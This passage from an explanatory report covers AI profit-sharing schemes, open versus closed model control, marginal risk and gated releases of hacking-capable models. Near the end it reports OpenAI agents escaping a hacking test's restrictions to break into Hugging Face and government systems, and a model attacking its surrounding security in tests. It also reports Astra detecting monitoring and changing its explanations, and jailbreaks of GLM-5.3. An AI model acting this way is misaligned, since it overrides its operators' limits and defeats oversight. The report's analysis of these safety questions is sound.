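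The owners of data centres earn more when chips are scarce, because customers bid against each other and the owners can charge well above their costs, even if every model is free. Competition drives the price down when chips are plentiful, and users keep the savings.

Openness helps users most when a model is small enough to run on a machine they already own. Someone running Qwen on a laptop pays only for electricity, and no company takes a share of what they earn with it. Most people would have to rent hardware to run the most capable models. A bookkeeper who lost their job to one of these models could download it and offer its services to former clients, but so could everyone else, so the price they could charge would barely cover the rent on the chips.

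## Can profit limits, charitable stakes or public shares spread the gains?

Most of the profits from AI will go to people who are already well off unless somebody redirects the money. The owners can promise to give some of it away, or a government can take a share of the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have made several kinds of promise, and American politicians have begun to propose that the government take shares.

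### OpenAI's limit on returns

When OpenAI turned to investors in 2019 because donations would not cover its plans, it limited what they could earn. Under this *capped-profit* arrangement, the first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that went to OpenAI's nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If their share of the profits came to $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion, but if it came to $400 million, they would keep all of it.

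Very few investments ever grow a hundredfold, so the limit cost investors little when they agreed to it. It mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, which is what its founders expected. Suppose $10 million had bought 1% of the company in 2019. At the $852 billion valuation of March 2026, that 1% would have been worth about $8.5 billion, and the cap would have sent $7.5 billion of it to the nonprofit. (In practice, later share sales would have reduced the 1%.)

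The cap was a term in OpenAI's agreements with its investors, so the company and the investors could agree to change it. The Economist reported in 2023 that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times the investment becomes about 620 times after ten years. Altman had argued that a cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not when there were many strong competitors, and OpenAI abolished it in October 2025. In exchange, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

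### Was 26% enough?

American law forbids a charity from working for the private benefit of insiders, so the price of this exchange mattered. OpenAI told the tax authorities in 2016 that it did not plan to develop commercial products. TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance* reports that by the time investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, some lawyers who advise nonprofits wondered whether it had reached the limits of how a charity may use a business. OpenAI answered that useful products, many of them free, were the best way to carry out its mission.

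Mowshowitz and other critics thought the nonprofit got far too little for giving up its right to everything above the caps. For example, if the caps had let investors and employees receive $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would have been entitled to everything beyond that.

| What OpenAI eventually pays its owners | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
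| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with 26% than under the profit caps as long as the total stays below about $1.35 trillion. Above that it does worse, and the gap quickly grows very large. This assumes the caps add up to $1 trillion, because the real figure is not public.

OpenAI replied that the nonprofit now has a lot of money before advanced AI arrives, instead of a claim that might pay out afterwards or never. The nonprofit also received the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and it still controls the company. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the deal followed negotiations with regulators.

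Whether the nonprofit lost depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. If OpenAI becomes an ordinary large technology company, a 26% stake is probably a good deal. If it captures a large part of the world economy, which is the case the cap was meant for, the nonprofit gave up a lot. But OpenAI had already agreed to let the caps rise, so the right to profits above them was worth less than it appears in the table.

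### $167 billion, mostly unspent

Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the OpenAI Foundation's latest tax filing. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held OpenAI shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to another $26.8 billion. This made it the largest American charity by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or about $1 for every $4,000 it owned.

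That comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation started the year with only about $14 million and did not get its stake until October. Before that it had been nearly inactive. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when the new for-profit arm took over most of the work. Its grants in 2024 totaled $7.6 million.

The Foundation has since begun to spend more. In March 2026 it promised $1 billion in grants over the following year for purposes including medical research and reducing the harm AI may do to jobs and children's mental health. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. It has also committed $25 billion without giving a date.

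Even spending $1 billion would use only 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's assets. American private foundations generally have to spend about 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation. It would also have to sell shares to spend that much. The stake is harder to undo than the profit cap was, because the Foundation owns the shares. But nobody can force the Foundation to spend faster, and sick people don't benefit from the shares while it keeps them.

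Brian Mittendorf, who studies nonprofit accounting at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that people look mainly at the money, but that it matters just as much whether the product serves humanity. If OpenAI's free chatbot is worth as much to its users as the surveys suggest, it has done more for them than the grants have. But competitors without a charitable owner also offer free chatbots, so this is a weak argument for the charitable stake.

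### What Anthropic's founders have promised

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Together, the pledged shares could be worth nearly $80 billion at the price from the company's latest private funding round (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The Associated Press valued them at $112 billion at the public offering price, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*. They were worth about $130 billion at the end of the first day's trading and about $117 billion by the following Monday.

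The founders can change their minds. The prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing and recipients open. They may give to charities that spend the money at once, or to private foundations and similar funds that can hold it for years. Sataua explains that a founder could part with 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders' joint vote is cast.

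The founders may still be sincere. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that he feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". A founder who broke such a public promise would look very bad, but nobody could sue them for it.

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic also committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to its stockholders' approval. The fund might make large donations or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers whom AI may harm. Faisal puts its holding at 846.8 million shares, worth roughly $74 billion in late November.

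Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline, but it does not have to. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, each increase built on the last and the board added 2% each time, the fund would own 11% of the company, or about $560 billion, by the time Anthropic was worth $5.1 trillion. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline, the rules for running the fund or a timetable for spending.

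Faisal considers the fund more concrete than the founders' pledges. It holds a known number of shares, but it is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic controls the shares until the fund gives them away. Anthropic chose this form over a conventional charity because it allows different kinds of giving. That flexibility may also let a future board change the fund's plans.

The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* reports that the company expects about 20% of its shares to go to the public good, including this fund, the founders' pledges and Anthropic's matching of employees' share donations. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, those shares would be worth $300 billion. That is far more than most charities ever have, but if Anthropic divided it equally among everyone in the world, each person would get a single payment of about $37.

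### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a more binding promise in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would sign a contract to give away part of its profits if those profits exceeded a certain fraction of world output, the value of everything produced in a year. It would sign before anyone knew which company would succeed.

O'Keefe and colleagues gave an example with brackets that work like those of an income tax. The last column below assumes a world output of $120 trillion, roughly today's figure.

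| Yearly profit as a fraction of world output | Share given away | The bracket in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | The first $120 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $12 trillion |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $2 trillion in one year. It pays nothing on the first $120 billion. The rest of the calculation is:

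1% × $1,080 billion = $10.8 billion

20% × $800 billion = $160 billion

The company owes $170.8 billion, which is 8.5% of its profit and about $21 for each person in the world.

No company has come close to such a profit. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned about $160 billion in 2022, and at today's world output it would have owed $0.4 billion. The $113 billion a year that Anthropic's shareholders may be hoping for would be slightly too little to require any payment. The clause therefore wouldn't help if AI companies became merely very profitable while many people lost their jobs.

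Its high threshold is also why companies might agree to it. A payment that is unlikely and probably decades away hardly affects what investors will pay for shares today. O'Keefe and colleagues thought a company could gain goodwill from employees and governments at this small expected cost. Even so, no leading developer is publicly known to have signed.

A court could enforce a signed contract, but not a pledge. Even with a contract, a company that wanted to avoid paying could reduce its reported profits, for example by spending more on research or moving income to a subsidiary outside the agreement. A company earning $2 trillion a year might also have more lawyers and political influence than any court or government is used to dealing with.

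### Shares for the whole world

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that companies develop AGI and that people and governments worldwide be able to buy their shares. Countries would be encouraged to invest even in a rival country's companies, perhaps up to 20% each. The host government would still regulate the companies but would promise not to nationalise them or impose punitive taxes.

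Companies could issue shares with different voting rights. In Bostrom's example, anyone could buy shares with one vote each, but shares with ten or a thousand votes might be available only to citizens of countries that accept certain rules for responsible AI. All shares would earn the same profit.

Bostrom prefers this to a new international institution for several reasons. Courts have long protected shareholders' property, whereas a body set up specially for AGI would have no such record. Powerful people in other countries would have less reason to sabotage or race against a company they partly owned. The model could also start immediately, and in June 2025 Bostrom thought the existing situation already roughly resembled it.

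He also argues that it would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. If the 4.2% of people who live in the United States owned the project equally and nobody else owned any of it:

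Gini coefficient = 1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for the world's shares is between 0.90 and 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

That range applies to the ideal version, in which the world's investors own AI companies as they own shares in general. Actual ownership of American companies is more concentrated. Suppose foreigners hold a fifth of the shares, and Americans hold the rest as unequally as in the Federal Reserve's figures. The coefficient is then about 0.98 if the foreign fifth belongs to the richest 5% of people outside the United States, and about 0.94 if it belongs to the richest 20%. This rough calculation leaves out workplace pensions, but it suggests that today's ownership is about as unequal as the government project Bostrom rejects. The advantage he claims would appear only if many more foreigners invested.

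People without savings cannot buy shares, and Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence. He asks whether any realistic alternative would give them more. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf, and taxes on the companies' profits would pay for public services. Government purchases work well for Norway, which already has a large fund, but much less well for a country that struggles to pay its teachers.

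Being allowed to buy a share is also different from receiving one, because someone who buys Anthropic shares at the market price gains only if the company does better than investors already expect. So the model lets more people benefit from future increases in the shares' value, but the founders and early investors keep what they have already made. The promise not to tax the companies punitively would also protect those fortunes.

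Bostrom considers a future so rich that this might not matter. If one person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everybody alive today could have ten solar systems. But he doubts this prospect would reassure anyone now, and, like the founders' pledges, it depends on a rich person's generosity.

Anthropic's stock-market listing brought his model somewhat closer to reality. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) separates profit from votes, as he suggested, but gives the founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The public therefore got part of the profits and much less of the control.

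### Half of every large AI company

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would make the largest AI companies hand over half of their shares to the public. Bostrom would have governments promise never to do this. A sovereign wealth fund is a collection of investments that belongs to a state.

Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) describes a plan to make any company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales pay a one-time tax of 50%, in shares instead of cash. Sanders expected the fund holding these shares to be worth nearly $7 trillion and to pay out 5% a year, which is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for every American. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions.

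A fund of $7 trillion requires companies worth $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth less than $2 trillion at the time, so most of the fund's value would have to come from much larger companies that also sell other things. These companies don't usually pay out 5% of their value each year, and OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money, so the fund would probably have to sell some of its shares every year to make the payments. Sanders said that the public could not lose money even if AI shares collapsed, which is true in the sense that it would have paid nothing for them. But if the shares lost half their value, the $1,000 payment would fall to $500.

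The tax would also make it harder for new companies to raise money. A startup that investors value at $10 billion would normally sell 10% of its shares to raise $1 billion. If the investors expect to lose half their shares when sales reach $200 million, they will want about 20% for the same money. Investors in companies that have already paid the tax might worry that Congress would repeat a "one-time" tax.

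Sanders argues that the public deserves a share because developers trained their models on humanity's books, art, conversations and research. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* reports his comparison with Norway and Alaska, which used oil money to build public funds. Norway's is worth $2.3 trillion, and Alaska's usually pays each resident $1,000 to $2,000 a year. The comparison is useful, but the oil was a public resource before anyone drilled for it, whereas private investors paid for the AI companies. Norway also spreads its risk by owning no more than 10% of any public company, as critics pointed out in TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

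The bill had virtually no chance of passing, according to that report, but milder versions have powerful supporters. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI, and Anthropic was open to similar ideas. President Trump said he was interested in the government owning part of the AI companies. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put the shares into investment accounts for children, while his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a levy on AI companies to support workers who lose their jobs.

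If the government buys shares at the market price, it transfers nothing from the owners to the public, and taxpayers gain only if the price rises later. A levy collects money from the companies whether or not their shares do well. Sanders's plan would transfer more than the other proposals, but almost all of it would go to Americans, even though people all over the world wrote the text the models were trained on.

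Goertzel had objected to Sanders's idea before the bill appeared. *Ben Goertzel Critiques Government Control of AI Companies* (Miller, 2026) reports his argument that it is dangerous for any single company or government to control AI, and that many people should develop AGI together in the open. On this view, public ownership would only move concentrated power from Silicon Valley to Washington.

This is a good objection to giving the commission votes. The president could nominate members who would use half of the votes in every large AI company for the president's purposes. The government would also regulate companies whose profits paid for its citizens' yearly cheques, so voters might resist any safety rule that made the cheques smaller. The objection does not apply to the payments, because a fund could own shares without voting them. Goertzel's alternative, a network where people sell AI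 services to one another, does not answer Sanders's concern about income, because someone whose skills AI has replaced may have nothing to sell.

### Binding promises and willing investors

Investors seem willing to accept charitable commitments if they are small or uncertain. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might make decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, and it still held the largest share sale in history. OpenAI's profit cap did not deter its first investors, but the company dropped it when it needed far more money and the cap might have cost investors a lot. National governments do not need investors' consent, but they mostly spend what they collect on their own citizens.

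| Device | Enforceability | Reach beyond one country | Effect on fundraising |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capped profit | Binding until OpenAI and its investors changed it | Possible, if the nonprofit chose | Small at first, larger as OpenAI grew |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | The Foundation owns the shares but has no deadline for spending | Possible, if the Foundation chooses | Small, since investors know about it in advance |
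| Anthropic founders' pledges | None | Possible, if the founders choose | Almost none, since the shares are their own |
| Anthropic's fund | Weak, since Anthropic owns the fund | Possible, if Anthropic chooses | Small, unless the fund grows a great deal |
| Windfall Clause | A court could enforce it, but a company must first sign | Worldwide, if the contract says so | Very small while huge profits seem unlikely |
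| Open Global Investment | Ordinary property law protects the shareholders | Wide, but only for those who can afford shares | Helpful, since more people can invest |
| Sanders's fund | Strong if it became law, until Congress repealed it | Almost none | Probably very harmful |

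## What can a developer control by keeping its model closed?

The developer of a closed model decides who may use it and what they may do with it, and none of the schemes for sharing AI's profits changes that. This control gives the developer several ways to limit harm, most of which it loses when it publishes the weights.

### Five kinds of control

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which it could not have recalled if a similar fault had turned up. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases and notes that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month.

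| Kind of control | While the model is closed | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing users | It can check who its customers are and turn some away | Anyone with a copy can use it or pass it on |
| Refusing requests | Safety training and separate filters block many harmful requests | Users can leave out the filters and alter the model |
| Watching for misuse | It can look for suspicious requests and close accounts | It cannot see what people do on their own machines |
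| Correcting faults | It can replace the model for everybody at once | It can offer a new version, but nobody has to adopt it |
| Withdrawing the model | It can switch the model off | It can stop offering downloads, but existing copies still work |

The second row covers two safeguards. A developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and it also runs separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. When people run an open-weight model themselves, they choose whether to run those programs. Fine-tuning can weaken the safety training, sometimes by accident. Casper and colleagues report that people have deliberately altered thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards.

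A developer can't undo the publication of a model's weights, because anyone who has the file can copy it. The developer can take down its own copy and ask websites such as Hugging Face to do the same, but it doesn't know who else has one. A licence can forbid certain uses, though the developer would have to find the people who break it to enforce it.

A developer that releases its model's weights may keep some influence if the model is too large for most people's machines. Many users then rent access from a hosting company, which knows what models it runs and could look for misuse at the developer's request, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The developer of a closed model can lose control suddenly if someone steals the weights, because the thief is then in the same position as someone who downloads an open model.

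### How much harm does a release add?

Much of the current debate about open weights goes back to a paper by Kapoor and colleagues. They argued that a model's ability to give dangerous information does not by itself make it dangerous, since Wikipedia may give the same information. They proposed asking instead about *marginal risk*, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow.

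To estimate how much an open model adds to the risk of misuse, a researcher first identifies the threat and who poses it, then describes how much of this harm already happens and how society defends against it. The researcher next presents evidence that the model increases the harm, assesses how easily the defences could improve, and states the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing emails to biological weapons, and found that six left out part of this analysis.

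They also judged that the marginal risk of models being used to find software flaws was low, because attackers already had automatic tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models let people without any skill make them on a laptop, and it was already too late to recall the models.

The first judgement no longer holds up well. It depended on two assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Those were reasonable in early 2024, but models can now find and exploit serious flaws with little human help.

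The answer also depends on what a release is compared with. Suppose ten companies take turns publishing a model that is 5% more dangerous than the best open one before it. Each can say that its release added little, yet the tenth model is 63% more dangerous than the one they started from. Comparing a release with a closed model raises a different difficulty, because the closed model's safeguards may not work well. Kapoor and colleagues never claimed that marginal risk could settle whether to release a model, since it leaves out the benefits and any unforeseen dangers.

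### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Developers usually test whether the version they publish refuses harmful requests, but a determined attacker would alter it first. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore deliberately made versions of it that were dangerous in biology and hacking, and measured what they could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes these tests, which assumed an attacker with expert staff and at least $1 million worth of computing.

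In biology, the altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and it led by one point on that one. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell short of its "High" level of danger, at which a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than an open-weight DeepSeek model that could search the web. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to what open models could do in biology. They had not altered the competing models in the same way, so their comparison probably exaggerated this small difference.

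OpenAI both set the danger level and decided whether the model had reached it. It asked three groups of outside experts to review the method and adopted many of their suggestions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). Written tests also can't show how a novice would manage in a real laboratory. Still, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test like OpenAI's before release.

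### Models that never learned the dangerous parts

If users can remove a model's reluctance to discuss a subject, a developer might instead keep the model from learning the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, mostly from EleutherAI and the British government's AISI, tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). To filter the training data, a simple program searched each document for suspicious words. In one version, a small language model then examined some of the documents the program had flagged. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

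Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on text filtered to remove dangerous topics and some on unfiltered text. The filtered models did much worse on tests of those topics but as well as the others on unrelated tests. Retraining had usually undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on text about biological threats.

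But a model can still use information it never learned if someone supplies it. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood every combination of attacks. Their models were small and trained on about a twenty-seventh as much text as DeepSeek's V3. Nobody knows whether a much larger model would work out the missing knowledge from harmless material.

OpenAI had less success. For gpt-oss it roughly halved the text from several biology collections, but the model did about as well in biology as a similar one trained on all of it, probably because a model can still learn a great deal from half of a very large collection. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of knowledge. This seriously limits filtering as a defense against hacking, because a programmer needs to know much of what an attacker knows to repair a flaw.

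### Selling a model without its most dangerous skills

A developer that keeps its model closed can choose who uses it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself, and did not offer it to the public. Anthropic instead gave access to a consortium of technology companies under the name Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Amazon's cloud service offered the model only to approved organisations and gave priority to companies and open-source programmers whose software very many people rely on, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains.

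These users found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). After a flaw is found, somebody still has to write a fix, and everybody who uses the software has to install it. But without the limited release, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws on the same day as these users.

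OpenAI restricted access to a model's hacking abilities instead of the whole model. On 1 September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking, meaning the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers received the full hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name them.

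Everyone else got a version with more safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further safeguards, including filters, stricter limits for accounts that look risky, and monitoring that can stop a task partway through. OpenAI admits these checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work on defence.

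Anthropic now sells one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is for the general public and has safeguards that limit what it does in hacking and biology, while Mythos 5.2 is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. A developer cannot separate users like this with open weights, because everybody who downloads the model gets all its abilities. Anthropic also keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

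### The arrival of GLM-5.3

Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about four months after Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to build attacks on part of the Chrome browser, and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 harder tasks from Anthropic, GLM-5.3 succeeded at four and its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at none. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

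Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think open models are dangerous. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many people in these companies sincerely hold their views on safety, but that cheaper open models also threaten the companies' business (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). But the American government's CAISI made its own assessment in September and found Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

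The AI researcher Nathan Lambert answered that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in more than a month (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, though it would be stronger if victims could usually tell which model an attacker had used. According to the IISD, a Canadian research institute, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises research for governments, found that misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace.

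### What closed developers failed to prevent

Closed models' safeguards often fail too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The hackers had presented their work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims, but only after the hackers had done some damage.

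An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers could get past leading models' safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If each attempt is equally likely to work and doesn't affect the others, that is a success rate of about 7% per attempt. A closed developer may notice the repeated failures and close the attacker's account, but someone with an open model can keep trying without anybody knowing.

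A developer's control over its customers does not prevent harm by its own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test escaped its restrictions and broke into Hugging Face. They also gained access to Australian and Canadian government computer systems, according to Tom's Hardware. No outside user had asked for this, and the company had kept its weights private. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it used for customers would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that it had protected its public service better than its own experiments.

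OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and built a test designed to draw models into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because in other tests Astra sometimes detected OpenAI's monitoring and changed its explanations. It might therefore also behave better in a test than elsewhere.

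Keeping their models closed gave these companies a chance to respond, but it did not stop the first attack. It may also have made outsiders too dependent on that response.

### What outsiders can do with the weights

Hugging Face's defence against OpenAI's agents is a good argument for openness. Hugging Face used open models during the attack because it had no access to closed ones that were capable enough, according to Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. A list of trusted defenders helps only the people on it, and someone has to draw it up before knowing who the next victim will be. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may never apply.

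Researchers need a model's weights to study what happens inside it, which many safety questions are about. With a closed model, they can mostly only ask questions and read the answers. The company's filters may interfere with an experiment, and the company may retire the model before anyone repeats the work. DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers examine a model close to the frontier. O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others can study what filtering does.

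Outside inspection also matters because a developer has a stake in what it finds. OpenAI reports that Astra behaves well, but outsiders without the weights can't examine it as deeply as OpenAI can. Publishing the weights lets critics examine a model without the developer's permission, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will, and some questions also require the training data, as Siegel argued.

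Businesses have more ordinary reasons to choose open models, including cost and privacy. The British bank Revolut cut its programming costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. Zuckerberg made the privacy argument for Llama. Kapoor and colleagues add that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may say, whereas users of an open model can adapt it to other laws, languages or opinions.

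Customers can also lose access to a closed model through no fault of their own, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of American export controls. Anthropic later restored access for a set of American organisations, with the government's approval. A company that can cut off criminals can also cut off any other user, and so can its government. The Cato Institute, in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, considers government restrictions on open models currently a bigger danger than the models themselves. That view is unsurprising from a libertarian think tank, but the Mythos case shows that the worry is realistic.

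These benefits do not cancel the risks, because they mostly go to people other than those who are harmed. Revolut's savings, for example, do not help someone whose data a criminal steals with GLM-5.3. The benefits also come from many kinds of models, while the most serious risks come mainly from a few of the most capable ones.

### Between open and closed

A developer can delay publication, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Casper and colleagues recommend giving more people access to a model in stages, so that the developer can look for unexpected uses and improve the safeguards while it still has control. Delay also gives defenders time to repair software, but only until another company publishes an equally capable model. That may take only a few months, since open models are usually about that far behind closed ones.

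DeepSeek announced a version of this approach in December 2026. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company will take every model it wants to publish, test it without the filters that protect its online service, and place it in one of three levels for each kind of risk.

| Level | The model's ability in a dangerous field | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
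|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | It must pass the usual safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | Extra analysis, strict safeguards and a committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | The committee's approval and evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

This rule applies the idea of marginal risk, and it has the same weakness as the earlier example of the ten companies. Whenever anyone publishes a more dangerous model, the L1 limit rises and DeepSeek may publish more models with only the usual tests. Also, the committee's regular members all come from DeepSeek, although it may invite outside experts. Even so, the policy lets DeepSeek hold back a model that it would once have published almost automatically.

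A developer can also give the weights only to people it has vetted. Meta tried this in February 2023 with the first LLaMA model, which it offered to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. Having fewer recipients and better security would reduce the risk of a leak, but a single leak is enough for the developer to lose control over who has the weights.

Some engineers want to make a leaked model less useful by keeping part of it on the developer's computers or by making it run only on particular chips. Casper and colleagues consider these methods unready, because attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part and special hardware would be too expensive for many users. A third method, running the model in encrypted form, currently works for models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest open models have.

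The least risky kind of openness is to publish safety methods and test results without the weights. A company that reads how a competitor filters its training data can do the same, while a criminal learns much less than they would from a finished model. Open-weight developers don't always publish their safety results. The Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety tests for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Closed companies such as OpenAI publish long safety reports, but outsiders usually can't repeat the tests that require the weights or switching off the safeguards.

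## Who controls the developer?

The people who run a company that sells access to a closed model can refuse a customer or delay a release. In a typical company, the shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed this arrangement so that investors cannot simply tell them to put profit first.

### What directors owe shareholders

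Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law governs their directors. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (Akin Gump, 2013) explains that those directors have traditionally had a duty to maximise the value of the shareholders' investment. In 2010 a Delaware judge applied this duty to the founders of the classified advertising website Craigslist. They had set up a defence against a minority shareholder, eBay, and argued that they were protecting a service to the community. The judge answered that people who choose to run a for-profit company must try to increase its value for the shareholders.

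The duty is looser in everyday business. Courts rarely overrule directors who have informed themselves and have nothing personal to gain. The board of an ordinary company could delay a dangerous AI model because it feared lawsuits or a ruined reputation, and a shareholder who sued would probably lose. The duty is strictest when directors sell control of the company, because they must then try to get the best price.

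OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's founding document. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

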